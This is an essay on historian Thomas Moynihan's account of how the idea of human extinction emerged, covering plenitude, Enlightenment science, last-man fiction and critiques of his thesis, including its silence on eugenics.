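# Thomas Moynihan's history of the idea of human extinction

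## Who Thomas Moynihan is and what he claims

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people came to think about human extinction. His central claim, set out in the book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), is that the idea that humanity could vanish for good while the physical universe carries on appeared only in the last few centuries, and that nobody could have had it before then. Stories about the end of the world are much older, probably as old as storytelling. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book, he ranks the idea of human extinction among the most important discoveries humans have made. He means "discovery" literally, in that people learned something true about their situation and it changed what they had reason to do.

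Moynihan's work uses two terms from present-day debate. An existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically cutting short humanity's potential. That includes a collapse that humanity survives but can never recover from. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Just after finishing *X-Risk*, Moynihan told the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus that he wanted the book to bring the ideas behind both terms to a larger public. Most of the history he tells, though, is about extinction specifically.

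### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan distinguishes the idea of human extinction from the older idea of apocalypse, found in the Book of Revelation. He calls the two "false friends", the linguists' term for words that look alike in two languages but mean different things. When Anti-Apocalyptus asked him how religious ideas of apocalypse relate to modern ideas of existential risk, he answered, "To be blunt, none."

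In the Christian Last Judgement, the world ends, but God separates the good souls from the bad and delivers the justice that was missing on Earth. History therefore has a purpose, and the dead continue to exist. Moynihan also concludes that nothing is really at stake in what people do, because the judgement will happen anyway. A Christian could fairly answer that an eternity in hell is at stake. Moynihan's point holds only for the moral order as a whole, because goodness will survive even if individual sinners are lost.

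In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills off humanity. The plague is not a judgment on anyone. Moynihan calls the novel the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which the rest of nature continues afterwards. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he said that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending, whereas extinction anticipates the ending of sense".

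Extinction as he understands it needs all of the following at once:

- No one continues or returns. There is no afterlife, no human-like god to keep human values going, and no later rebirth of the world or the species.
- The physical universe outlasts us and goes on without any aim.
- The event carries no moral lesson. It doesn't punish, reward or reveal anything.

He grants that some traditions outside Christianity meet some of these conditions, but claims that none meets them all. This claim depends heavily on his definition. An ancient author who describes the death of every human being still doesn't count if he expects humans to come back. Moynihan excludes even Lucretius for this reason, though the Roman poet wrote that humankind would perish. Since Lucretius was a materialist, religion can't have been the only obstacle. Moynihan places more emphasis on the principle of plenitude, the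 doctrine that whatever can happen will happen, so that nothing possible is lost for good.

Moynihan has also said what would refute him. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane, asked what would shake his confidence in evolution, is supposed to have answered "a Precambrian rabbit", meaning a fossil mammal in rocks far too old to hold one. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that his equivalent would be a writer of 300 BC who discussed humanity's future with as much insight and detail as Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020). He conceded that this sets the goalposts very wide, and it does, because an ancient author could have shown a full grasp of extinction in two sentences without anticipating Ord's whole book. Even those two sentences would damage the claim that the thought was impossible.

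He is more careful about dates. Palaeontologists assume that the oldest known fossil of a species is almost never the first animal of its kind, because so few animals leave fossils. Moynihan applies the same caution to ideas, most of which nobody wrote down. He doesn't expect to find the first person to have had an idea, but he trusts the overall pattern in the record.

Moynihan has revised one part of the distinction since the book. In the same interview, he said that in *X-Risk* he had attached too much unique significance to humanity. He now says extinction would cut off the effort to make the world better, including for animals and other sentient beings.

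### Career

Moynihan began following the topic in 2012 and pursued it in a doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford, with a thesis titled *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). He probably finished the doctorate in 2019. He gives that year in his biography on the podcast directory Podchaser, and Oxford's archive lists 4 June 2019 as the thesis's deposit date. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him as having finished in 2018.

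He then worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, and held a visiting post in history at St Benet's Hall. A grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded his work with the institute. *Elites Against Extinction*, a hostile essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls him the institute's "informal in-house historian" and treats the connection as no accident. However, he had been working on extinction for years before he had the grant. The institute closed in 2024.

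Moynihan is affiliated with Cambridge and, more loosely, with the Berggruen Institute, a non-profit organisation. Big Think's undated author page, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists him as a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and an affiliate researcher of Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of computation that Benjamin Bratton has directed at the Berggruen Institute since 2022. The Cambridge link looks current, since the publisher of his latest book, *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026), gives his affiliation as Cambridge University. The Antikythera link has probably lasted too, since he contributed to its 2025 journal volume, according to e-flux's *Antikythera Journal*. His role there may be minor, because at the start of the programme the Berggruen Institute spoke of more than 75 affiliate researchers, who would join its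 teams for workshops and talks.

### From Derrida to the Enlightenment

Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that he came out of a corner of the humanities where students learned Derrida instead of Quine. Jacques Derrida founded deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for places where a text undermines its own claims. W.V. Quine was an American logician who treated philosophy as continuous with natural science. Moynihan also picked up posthumanism, whose proponents deny that humans have a privileged place among beings and distrust the Enlightenment for having given them one. He began reading Enlightenment thought in order to dismantle it, but much of what he read convinced him.

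Moynihan's examples are beliefs that hardly anyone would defend now. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley argued that mice and mosquitoes were useful because they filled the places where no humans lived, which kept the value in the world from falling below a certain level. Alexander Pope held in his *Essay on Man* that everything happens for a good end, including the destruction of the Earth, and thought it a mercy that we don't know when that will come. He compared us to a lamb licking the hand of its slaughterer. Moynihan calls this barbaric and takes our revulsion at it as plain evidence of moral progress. Pope and Paley both belong to the long eighteenth century, so the examples fit a story of slow correction within the Enlightenment better than one of a clean break at its start.

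He offers this account of his conversion with "a pinch of salt", and he doesn't claim to be neutral. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that history is more than an inert collection of facts and is also an argument about how to act now. His argument is that reasoning beings who have learned that they could disappear are responsible for making sure they don't. It helps to read *X-Risk* knowing that he wants its story to persuade.

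Moynihan's first two books were published by Urbanomic, a small British press with a strong philosophical character. A short profile by Raster credits the press with fostering accelerationism and speculative realism. Accelerationists want to speed up the technological forces that capitalism has released, hoping to get beyond capitalism or, in some versions, beyond humanity. Speculative realists argue that philosophy can describe the world as it is apart from human minds. Speculative realism is close to Moynihan's interests because extinction, in his sense, requires a world that continues without anyone in it.

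Some of the philosophers around the press are called neorationalists. Peter Wolfendale, in his *Introduction* to Urbanomic's *The Revenge of Reason*, writes that people apply the label to Ray Brassier, Reza Negarestani and himself, although none of them chose it. He says they all defend reason without relying on intuition. Unlike Descartes, Leibniz and Spinoza, Wolfendale denies that the mind can see any truths directly, even truths about what reason is or where its limits lie. He also thinks the study of computation has repeatedly undermined our everyday picture of thinking. Vincent Le reads Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) as a sustained reply to the antihumanism of Nick Land, the British philosopher most associated with accelerationism, although the book never names him.

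Moynihan has engaged more plainly with Negarestani than with any other neorationalist. His review article *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019) discusses Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* and opens with a quotation about an Enlightenment that is scarred and emaciated but undaunted. The sympathy is understandable, given that Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that humans are the animals who admit they can be wrong and hand their corrections on to the next generation.

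### *Spinal Catastrophism*

Moynihan published his first book, *Spinal Catastrophism: A Secret History*, in the same year he received his doctorate. It treats the backbone as a record of evolutionary disaster. According to the doctrine in the title, upright posture is an accident of natural history, the spine preserves the traumas that produced it, and mental illness is fundamentally a spinal complaint. In its description of the book, the publisher Urbanomic traces this idea to geology, early psychoanalysis, German Romantic philosophy and the theory of recapitulation, which holds that a developing organism repeats the history of its ancestors.

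Much of the material is ordinary history. For example, Moynihan writes about "railway spine", a Victorian diagnosis for passengers who reported back pain, bad sleep and memory loss after being shaken in train accidents. Autopsies found no physical cause, and people who had only witnessed an accident began to report the same symptoms. Some sued the railways. Doctors and theorists disagreed over whether these patients were hysterical or whether fast travel had returned the spine to some primitive state. Lau (2021), a scholar and poet with scoliosis, singles out the diagnosis in his response to the book.

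However, Daniel Charles Barker, the man behind the doctrine, is fictional. He was invented by the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a 1990s group around Land that mixed philosophy with made-up people and documents. An extract from the book on Urbanomic's site introduces him as a professor of "Anorganic Semiotics", born in 1952, who coined the term in 1992 and later disappeared, leaving papers that circulate in censored copies. Xenogothic's *Spinal Catastropism* (2019), a blog post on the book's launch that October, praises Moynihan for continuing the CCRU's tradition. Erkan (2019), in *Unveiling Thomas Moynihan's Spinal Catastrophism*, points out that Moynihan even cites Barker's imaginary article by journal, volume and issue, and leaves readers to discover the fiction for themselves. Some readers may not discover it, and Lau describes Barker as a late twentieth-century thinker without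 any sign that he is fictional.

Woodard (2021), who reviewed *Spinal Catastrophism* for the journal *PULSE*, wasn't sure whether he had read theory about fiction or fiction presented as theory. He enjoyed the book, but complained that it barely discusses race even though it draws so heavily on old biology, given how later thinkers used skull-measuring and ideas of evolutionary rank.

*X-Risk* drops the invented professor and treats old theories differently. In the earlier book, Moynihan values discarded ideas for the odd connections they open up, whether or not they are true. In *X-Risk* he wants to know which mistake kept people from seeing that they could die out, and who corrected it. He had already been working on extinction for seven years by 2019, so it would be wrong to explain the change as a young man giving up his postmodern habits.

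The last chapter of *Spinal Catastrophism* connects the two books. As Erkan summarises it, the chapter discusses the nineteenth-century pessimist Eduard von Hartmann, who wanted to end suffering. Hartmann thought human extinction wouldn't be enough, because the world would eventually produce another humanoid species. One would have to abolish the possibility of nervous systems everywhere. *X-Risk* traces the decline of this belief that something like us must return.

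### The four phases

Moynihan divides the history into four periods, each with a prevailing attitude to whether human values could be lost:

- **Indestructible value (prehistory to 1600).** People saw morality as part of the fabric of the cosmos and could not conceive of a world permanently without minds.
- **Cosmic nonchalance (1600–1800).** They accepted that whole planets could perish, but assumed that humans or their like lived elsewhere or would appear again.
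- **Cosmic loneliness (1800–1950).** They came to suspect that most of the universe is lifeless, and that human extinction would be irreversible, though hardly imminent.
- **Astronomical value (since about 1950).** Nuclear weapons made extinction a matter of policy, and some thinkers concluded that in an empty universe a great deal might depend on human survival.

The boundaries between these ages are rough, and Moynihan's own timeline includes exceptions. It records that Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s, well within the age of nonchalance, that our species would disappear for ever along with the Earth. Moynihan also notes that belief that humanoids would inevitably evolve again was still strong in 1918, deep in the age of loneliness.

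## Before 1800: why extinction was unthinkable and what changed

### The principle of plenitude

The American historian Arthur Lovejoy gave the principle of plenitude its name in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Talking to 80,000 Hours, Moynihan distinguished three strengths of it:

- Whatever can happen will happen.
- Whatever can happen will happen reliably, again and again.
- Everything that can happen is happening right now, and always will be.

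People could believe this without thinking humans were special. They only needed a certain idea of what "possible" means. Today we usually call something possible if it involves no contradiction, whether or not it ever happens. According to Moynihan, ancient thinkers called something possible if it sometimes happens. A guarantee of our return then follows in a few steps:

1. A thing is possible only if it happens at some time.
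2. Humans exist now, so humans are possible.
3. What is possible stays possible.
4. Suppose every human dies. Humans are still possible afterwards, so they will exist again, however long the gap.

Moynihan tends to go straight from step 2 to step 4, but the argument relies heavily on step 3. If being possible only means happening at least once, humanity has already met the requirement and could disappear forever tomorrow. To rule out extinction, one must also believe that anything achievable now will always be achievable, a belief Moynihan does attribute to the ancients.

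Aristotle wrote in *On the Heavens* that "anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable". In Moynihan's reconstruction, Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish for good, it would already have done so, because the world has an infinite past. But the world is full of species, so they can't vanish for good. Aristotle thought about knowledge in the same way. In a passage of the *Metaphysics* quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he supposes that each art and science has probably "often been developed as far as possible and has again perished". In the *Meteorology* he says that the same opinions return among people infinitely often.

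It is debatable how firmly Aristotle held the principle of plenitude. In *On Interpretation* he says that a cloak that could be cut up may wear out first, which means that some possibilities are never realized. The principle can still hold if it applies only to kinds of thing, since people do cut up other cloaks, and it would then still cover species, which are kinds. Still, this leaves more room for argument than Moynihan allowed when he told 80,000 Hours that scholars of the subject don't dispute how dominant plenitude was before the late Middle Ages.

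Lucretius is the hard case for the claim that extinction was unthinkable, because he didn't believe that a god looked after humanity. He wrote that the world is ageing and will one day fall apart. He also mentioned creatures that no longer exist, which he considered monsters that could not survive. But he held that nothing in creation is the only one of its kind, so "you can have no final instance of a dying kind", and that other worlds must have peoples of their own. He also thought that another world would eventually form after ours died. So he expected everyone on Earth to die, but he did not expect humankind to end.

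Christians couldn't accept endless cycles, since they believed the world had a beginning and would have an end. They argued from God's goodness instead. Augustine thought that individual things can gain or lose goodness while creation as a whole stays equally good. Aquinas held that God could not have improved this world without making a different one. It follows that nobody can make the world better or worse overall. Moynihan first called this outlook "indestructible value", but Toby Ord pointed out that the name covers only losses, not gains, and Moynihan has since tried "invariable value".

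Theologians also helped make human extinction thinkable. Around 1100 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali began to treat whatever is logically coherent as possible, and over the next two centuries Islamic and Christian philosophers developed the idea. They wanted God to have been free to make a different world, so there had to be possibilities he never realized. Moynihan, in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, calls the consequences accidental, because these writers meant to exalt God but ended up with a universe that had no built-in reason to suit human minds. William of Ockham imagined a world without human minds, although he and his contemporaries believed that God would never make one.

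### Other worlds with people on them

Moynihan argues that when Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, he made the comfort easier to keep rather than ending it. If the stars are suns, they probably have planets, and if our planet has people, theirs probably do too. Bernard de Fontenelle popularised this idea in *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686). An infinite universe full of Earths also suited the strongest version of plenitude, because it gave everything possible a place to happen.

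Astronomers of the time had seen supernovae and accepted that suns and planets could perish, but they didn't think it mattered much. In Popular Science's *Aliens used to keep our fear of extinction at bay*, Moynihan quotes a British astronomer who wrote in 1750 that the loss of our planet would matter as little as births and deaths do on Earth. Immanuel Kant similarly wrote in his *Universal Natural History* (1755) that nature makes up for every world that perishes by producing others elsewhere.

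Much of the argument for these other peoples rested on a dislike of waste. The French naturalist Georges Buffon asked whether it wasn't worthier to imagine rational beings everywhere than a universe that was a desert of lifeless matter. The astronomer Edmond Halley applied the same thinking to the inside of the Earth and concluded that it must be inhabited.

Belief in life on other planets made human extinction less troubling only if the aliens were like us. If other planets held only intelligent creatures with no notion of justice, the end of the Earth would still be the end of nearly everything humans value. Moynihan says that until about 1900 writers often assumed that extraterrestrials were human-like and shared our morals, and even our taste in art. Others expected humans to reappear after going extinct. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked Denis Diderot whether humans would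 go extinct, he said yes, but that the two-legged animal called man would evolve again after some millions of years.

### Fossils, populations and comets

In *Existential risk and human extinction* (*Futures*, 2020), Moynihan credits three new sciences with making extinction thinkable: geoscience, demography and the mathematics of probability.

Medieval scholars had explained fossils as jokes of nature, stones that merely looked like animals. Once people accepted that fossils came from real animals, they had to explain where those animals had gone. In the late seventeenth century Robert Hooke answered that some species were "quite lost", which Moynihan considers the first unequivocal endorsement of extinction. The naturalist John Ray preferred to think that the unfamiliar shellfish found as fossils were still alive in some unexplored part of the sea.

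It was harder to claim that mammoths survived somewhere unexplored than to claim the same of shellfish. During the eighteenth century, people dug up enormous bones in Siberia and America, but Thomas Jefferson remained confident into the 1790s that mammoths still lived in the unexplored parts of America. In that decade, Georges Cuvier compared the anatomy of such fossils with that of living animals and showed that they belonged to species nobody could find alive. By 1800 he had identified 23 such species.

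Geologists also learned that for a long time the Earth had no life on it. (We now know that simple life appeared early, but animals and people are recent.) This undermines Aristotle's argument, which depends on an infinite past in which everything possible has already happened. If intelligent life is new, its survival so far is very weak evidence that it can't disappear.

Buffon heated balls of iron and other materials, timed how long they took to cool, and scaled the results up to a globe the size of the Earth. In 1778 he concluded that the planet was about 75,000 years old and that life would last roughly another 93,000 years before the planet grew too cold. The numbers are far too small, but Moynihan credits him with the first experimental calculation of how long the Earth would stay habitable. Buffon also suggested that people could delay the cooling by keeping more livestock, which he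 thought would warm the planet.

However, a naturalist could accept that species had died out and still believe they might return. In the 1830s, the geologist Charles Lyell thought the iguanodon might reappear when the right conditions returned. Moynihan quotes the theologian Edward Nares, who wrote a few years later, "Here then is no extinction for us".

Demography began in the late seventeenth century with scholars trying to price annuities, which pay a yearly income until the buyer dies. They found regular patterns in the records of births and deaths. In *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, Moynihan argues that such work let people see humanity as a single population, and therefore as something that could die out. His main example is Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721), a novel in letters in which one correspondent claims to have calculated that the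 world has been losing people since antiquity and will be uninhabited within ten centuries. No such decline was happening, but to imagine it Montesquieu had to treat humanity as a single quantity that could fall to zero without a flood or the Last Judgement.

Probability theory depended on the medieval idea of unrealised possibilities, because working out the odds of a throw requires counting the faces of the die that didn't come up. Gerolamo Cardano did this for dice in 1564. In 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande did it for the end of the world, by estimating the chance that a comet crossing the Earth's orbit would arrive when the Earth was at the crossing. The orbit is about 940 million kilometres long and the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so at any moment the Earth takes up about one part in 74,000 of its track. Parisians panicked even though Lalande's own figure was 1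 in 76,000, according to Moynihan, who gave it from memory as 73,000 in his interview.

Lalande could start from measured orbits. But for a disaster without precedent there are no past cases to count, so one has to treat probability as a degree of belief that new evidence can raise or lower. Thomas Bayes supplied a rule for updating such beliefs in an essay published in 1763, though he wasn't thinking about disasters. In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that even a very small chance of a collision adds up over long periods. He still expected civilisation to re-emerge afterwards and repeat its history.

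Baron d'Holbach had already gone further than Laplace. He was a materialist like Lucretius, but he ridiculed the idea that other planets have inhabitants like us. He held that our species belongs to the Earth and depends on its particular conditions, so it would disappear with the planet. According to Popular Science, he also noticed that the belief in inhabited planets had kept people from seeing this. The contrast with Lucretius supports Moynihan's thesis, because neither man relied on a caring god and the main difference between them is plenitude. D'Holbach fits less well into Moynihan's account of causes, because he wrote in the 1770s, before Cuvier settled the question of fossils and before Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which Moynihan treats as the culmination of Enlightenment philosophy.

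### From Kant to responsibility

Moynihan doesn't think the sciences alone were enough, and Lyell's iguanodon suggests that he is right. People also had to stop assuming that the universe preserves what is good. Moynihan credits David Hume and, above all, Kant with separating how the world is from how we would like it to be. Kant noticed that some ideas guide our thinking without describing anything. Scientists are right to prefer simple explanations, for example, but that doesn't make the universe simple. Similarly, we may feel that an empty planet would be a waste, but that feeling isn't evidence that planets are inhabited.

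Kant continued to believe in extraterrestrials. In the *Critique*, as Hear This Idea notes, he offered to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. This is compatible with Moynihan's account, because people bet on things they could be wrong about. Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that people stopped presuming an answer about alien life before they had evidence, and that this change had nothing to do with how many aliens there really are.

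Moynihan then moves from this separation of facts and values to ethics. Put together from his essay for the Journal of the History of Ideas blog and his interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Values are not part of nature. They are rules that rational beings choose to bind themselves by.
2. So values last only as long as there are beings to uphold them.
3. Nothing in nature guarantees that such beings will return if they die out.
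4. Every obligation needs someone who can act on it.
5. So the first obligation of rational beings is to make sure that rational beings survive.

He calls this "the imperative behind all imperatives" and thinks that anyone who tries to act ethically must eventually arrive at it.

Moynihan's history supports step 3 but doesn't establish step 5. The duty to keep promises needs people who can keep them, but it doesn't require that there always be such people, just as the rules of chess don't require people to keep playing forever. Moynihan needs another premise, for instance that a world with moral beings is better than one without. Most people would probably accept that premise, but not because of anything Cuvier found.

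The Los Angeles Review of Books essay calls *X-Risk* "wildly Panglossian", after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Taken literally, the charge is unfair, since Moynihan's main point is that nothing guarantees a good outcome. But he presents the discovery that humanity could go extinct as a triumph of Enlightenment reason, and readers caught up in that story may not notice that the duty to prevent extinction needs a separate argument.

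The Marquis de Sade accepted the same science but drew the opposite moral. In *Philosophy in the Boudoir* (1795) he pointed out that Buffon had counted several extinct species and that their loss had left Nature unaffected. He argued that wiping out the human race would do Nature a service. Moynihan replies that Sade had merely inverted plenitude, because he still looked to nature for moral guidance and now believed that it called for destruction. It is a good reply, but it also prevents Moynihan from using nature's indifference as a reason for humanity to survive.

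Moynihan has a better argument, which he also gave to Anti-Apocalyptus. People have been badly wrong about what matters, and we are probably wrong about some of it now, so it would be rash to end history before finding out. Extinction is also the one mistake nobody can learn from. In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he described it as the end of all ability to regret past mistakes. This argument doesn't need Kant, and the history helps here because it records people correcting large errors. A pessimist who expected later generations to cause more suffering than they prevented could still reject it.

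Moynihan's later admission that the book gave humanity too much unique significance affects step 2. If animals matter morally, as he now stresses, then value doesn't end with us. A fox's pain would still be bad after the last human had died. The world would have lost anyone who could recognise this and do something about it, which would be a grave loss. The revised view also implies that people are responsible for more harm. Buffon, for example, was pleased that humans were killing off wild species and thought they were beautifying the Earth.

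### Proving that nobody had a thought

Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that historians of ideas often want to show that an idea was unthinkable, not just that nobody had thought of it. To do that, they have to explain what stood in the way, as well as search old books and find nothing. Moynihan's explanation is plenitude. His model for this approach is Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability*, which argues that the modern concept of probability was unavailable until around 1600. That example should make him cautious, because he himself mentions newer research that finds merchants reasoning about probability in a recognisably modern way around 1300.

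Moynihan compares missing ancient books to missing fossils, which create a bias that palaeontologists call the Signor–Lipps effect. The comparison works if the gaps are more or less random, but the gaps in ancient literature aren't. Ancient books survive largely because somebody chose to copy them, and for many centuries in western Europe that person was usually a monk. Most of what Epicurus wrote is lost, and a materialist who thought humanity would end for good is the sort of author whose work we should expect to be missing.

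Moynihan sets a much stricter test for a counterexample than for authors who support him. His "Precambrian rabbit" would be an ancient author as thorough as Ord. Yet he counts d'Holbach as support for a few remarks, and Hume for part of a sentence saying that man will "partake", like every animal and vegetable. In the original, Hume compares the world to a body that grows old and thinks it probable that humans will share in its changes. He may have had extinction in mind, but he doesn't say so. By the standard applied to d'Holbach and Hume, an ancient author would need only a few lines saying that everyone will die, that nobody like us lives elsewhere or will come back, and that the universe will carry on.

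Even if no such lines turn up, "unthinkable" is probably too strong. Lucretius denied that a dying kind can have a last member, so he must have understood what a last member would be. In his timeline, Moynihan describes everyone before 1600 as unable to think of a possible world without minds, yet he lists Ockham's thought experiments about one under the same heading. More accurately, some people could form the idea but had what seemed to them good reasons to dismiss it. Moynihan can concede this without much damage to his argument, since people won't prepare for a danger they have dismissed any more than for one they can't imagine. But the discovery then looks more like a slow change of belief, which is hard to date. In a rival history, the philosopher Émile P. Torres puts the decisive change in the nineteenth century.

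Moynihan's history covers more than two thousand years, and he relies on other people's expertise for much of it. He told 80,000 Hours that he can't read ancient Greek, so he works from translations and specialist scholarship. His popular writing also contains slips. The Popular Science essay dates a declaration by Galileo to the 1660s and Halley's reasoning about the inner Earth to 1753, but each man had died at least a decade earlier.

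The subtitle of *X-Risk* refers to "humanity", but Moynihan confined the book to the Western tradition because he found too little scholarship on the others in languages he could read. He was only beginning to look at other traditions when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He saw something like plenitude in a passage of the *Bhagavad Gita*. The Aztecs came closer to the idea of extinction, since they believed that they were living under the fifth and final sun, and some scholars apparently think they expected no universe after it. But they also believed that their sacrifices kept the cosmos going, whereas extinction in Moynihan's sense requires a universe that doesn't depend on us. His claim that no older tradition meets all his conditions is preliminary, because many traditions remain to be examined.

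Even in Europe, the evidence comes from the few people who wrote. Moynihan suspects that the rest were too busy staying alive to think about abstract questions of logic and metaphysics. He may be right about that, but the Black Death killed around 60 per cent of Europe's population, according to his timeline. Villagers who had buried most of their neighbours could have wondered whether anyone would be left, even if they had never thought about possibility in the abstract.

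## From 1800 to 1945: last men, a dying universe and plans for survival

### Last men

Soon after Cuvier had made the extinction of other animals hard to deny, poets and novelists began to write about our own. Moynihan credits the first fiction about a last man to Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, a former priest whose novel *The Last Man* came out in 1805, the year he killed himself. In the story the soil is worn out and hardly anyone can have children. One fertile couple, Omegarus and Syderia, could still continue the species, but God sends Adam to persuade Omegarus to leave Syderia so that the Last Judgement can begin. Omegarus obeys. Humanity dies out on Earth, but God planned this and the dead begin to rise, so by Moynihan's definition it is an apocalypse rather than an extinction.

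Mary Shelley reused the title in 1826 and dropped the divine plan. Her plague leaves Lionel Verney, as far as he knows, the only person alive. He wanders through an empty Rome, then sails away with a dog. Nature carries on around him, so Moynihan counts the novel as the first proper picture of extinction. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness", written in the cold summer of 1816 after the eruption of Mount Tambora, doesn't qualify because the sun goes out and the plants, winds and tides die along with the people.

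Shelley was only narrowly first, though. In 1824 the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi wrote a comic dialogue, published in 1827, set after all humans have gone. In the passage that Hear This Idea quotes, the earth doesn't feel that anything is missing and "the rivers aren't tired of flowing". Leopardi goes further than Shelley, whose narrator is still alive on the last page. Moynihan told FUTURES Podcast that he could think of barely any films that show the world continuing after everyone has gone, since it is hard to tell a story about the end of all storytelling. Leopardi avoided this problem by making his speakers a goblin and a gnome.

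### Heat death

These writers could imagine extinction but did not necessarily expect it. In the middle of the century, physicists gave people a reason to expect it. Heat flows from hot things to cold things and never back by itself. Engines and living bodies can only do work while such differences exist, and everything they do uses up some of the difference. Eventually the whole universe should settle at one temperature, a state called heat death, in which all its energy would remain but none would be usable. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, drew the conclusion for the Earth in 1852. Moynihan uses the later date of 1865, when Rudolf Clausius gave the name "entropy" to the quantity that keeps increasing.

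Some writers found the prospect depressing. In 1873 Friedrich Nietzsche told a fable about clever animals who invented knowledge and died when their star grew cold. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley forecast in *Body and Will* (1883) that the last few families would live in "snowhuts near the equator" (quoted in Torres 2026, *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*). In 1895 H.G. Wells sent his time traveller to a cold and dying Earth. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that all human achievements were "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system".

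However, Moynihan thinks that the prospect of heat death did little to make extinction seem urgent, partly because estimates at the time put it tens of millions of years away. Many of Darwin's early readers also took evolution to mean improvement, and they worried more that humanity would degenerate than that it would disappear. From the 1830s, geologists and astronomers stopped explaining things by sudden catastrophes and preferred slow, steady causes. This discouraged research on large disasters for more than a century.

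Moynihan adds that as late as 1918 many people expected something like us to evolve again if we died out. They reasoned that humans had descended from apes and crowded out rivals such as the Neanderthals, so another primate might take our place.

Heat death should have ended that hope, since nothing can evolve without usable energy. But the Sun would keep burning long after a plague or a comet impact, so the Victorians could accept one irreversible ending, too distant to do anything about, and still expect nature to repair every nearer disaster.

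### Leaving Earth

A few people thought about prevention. Byron wondered whether men might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and in an 1844 story the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded and exhausted humanity blowing itself up. Moynihan calls this the first speculation on omnicide, meaning human extinction caused by human action. He also credits Odoevsky with the first visions of an economy that extends into space to avoid such an end. Moynihan dates general worry about self-inflicted extinction later, to around 1900, and more firmly to the years after the First World War.

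The Russian cosmists turned the idea of leaving Earth into a programme. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocket science, concluded that humanity could only survive in the long run by settling elsewhere. Tsiolkovsky did the technical work. In 1895 he described a shell around the Sun that would capture all its light, an idea now known as a Dyson sphere, and in 1903 he published a scientific study of space travel. Moving to other planets protects against disasters that destroy only one planet, and moving to other stars protects against the death of the Sun. Neither protects against heat death, and they may not help against dangers the settlers bring with them, such as war.

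Fedorov is awkward for Moynihan's claim that religious ideas of apocalypse have nothing to do with modern ideas of existential risk. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who wanted science to raise the dead, and he thought we would need other planets to house them. Most Christians saw the Last Judgement as fixed, but Fedorov thought the Bible's prophecies of doom would come true only if people failed to do their duty.

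### Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon

Moynihan credits J.B.S. Haldane and the physicist J.D. Bernal with being the first to coherently combine these ideas, around 1930. They connected the risk of extinction with humanity's long-term potential, space settlement and the redesign of human beings. In Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927), people draw so much power from the tides that the Moon eventually comes too close and breaks up, destroying life on Earth. By then a minority has bred a new kind of human able to live on Venus. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal proposed hollow globes in space, each housing tens of thousands of people, and thought that some humans would replace most of their bodies with machinery.

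The parts of the synthesis depend on each other. The future is only worth protecting on this scale if it could be very long or very good, and living in space could make it so. People would need different bodies to live there comfortably, and the science that could give them those bodies could also kill them.

Haldane added that if civilisation collapsed but humanity survived, there was no guarantee that an advanced civilisation would arise again. Laplace had taken such a recovery for granted. Bostrom's later concept of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent collapse of this kind.

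The novelist Olaf Stapledon carried the synthesis furthest. *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen successive human species over two billion years. In *Star Maker* (1937), a disembodied narrator tours inhabited worlds and watches many ruin themselves. Moynihan calls that book a comparative study of omnicide. Stapledon's universe is full of intelligent life, like Fontenelle's, but the other worlds no longer offer much comfort because their people are in as much danger as we are.

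### The missing word

Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, wrote the 2021 Los Angeles Review of Books essay that calls *X-Risk* "Panglossian". He mainly charges that Moynihan deliberately left the word "eugenics" out of the book's 424 pages. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by influencing or deciding who had children. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, launched the movement in 1883, and Harper argues that human extinction was one of eugenicists' favourite subjects.

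Harper's best evidence concerns people Moynihan admires. According to Harper, Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". He also presents Haldane's enthusiasm for ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb, as anticipating the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone. But in *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined that ectogenesis had saved civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". In a 1931 national broadcast on "The Remaking of Man", Stapledon spoke rapturously of a eugenic future and warned that some accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man". His friend, the biologist Julian Huxley, said in 1936 that unless eugenics was widely adopted, "Humanity will gradually destroy itself".

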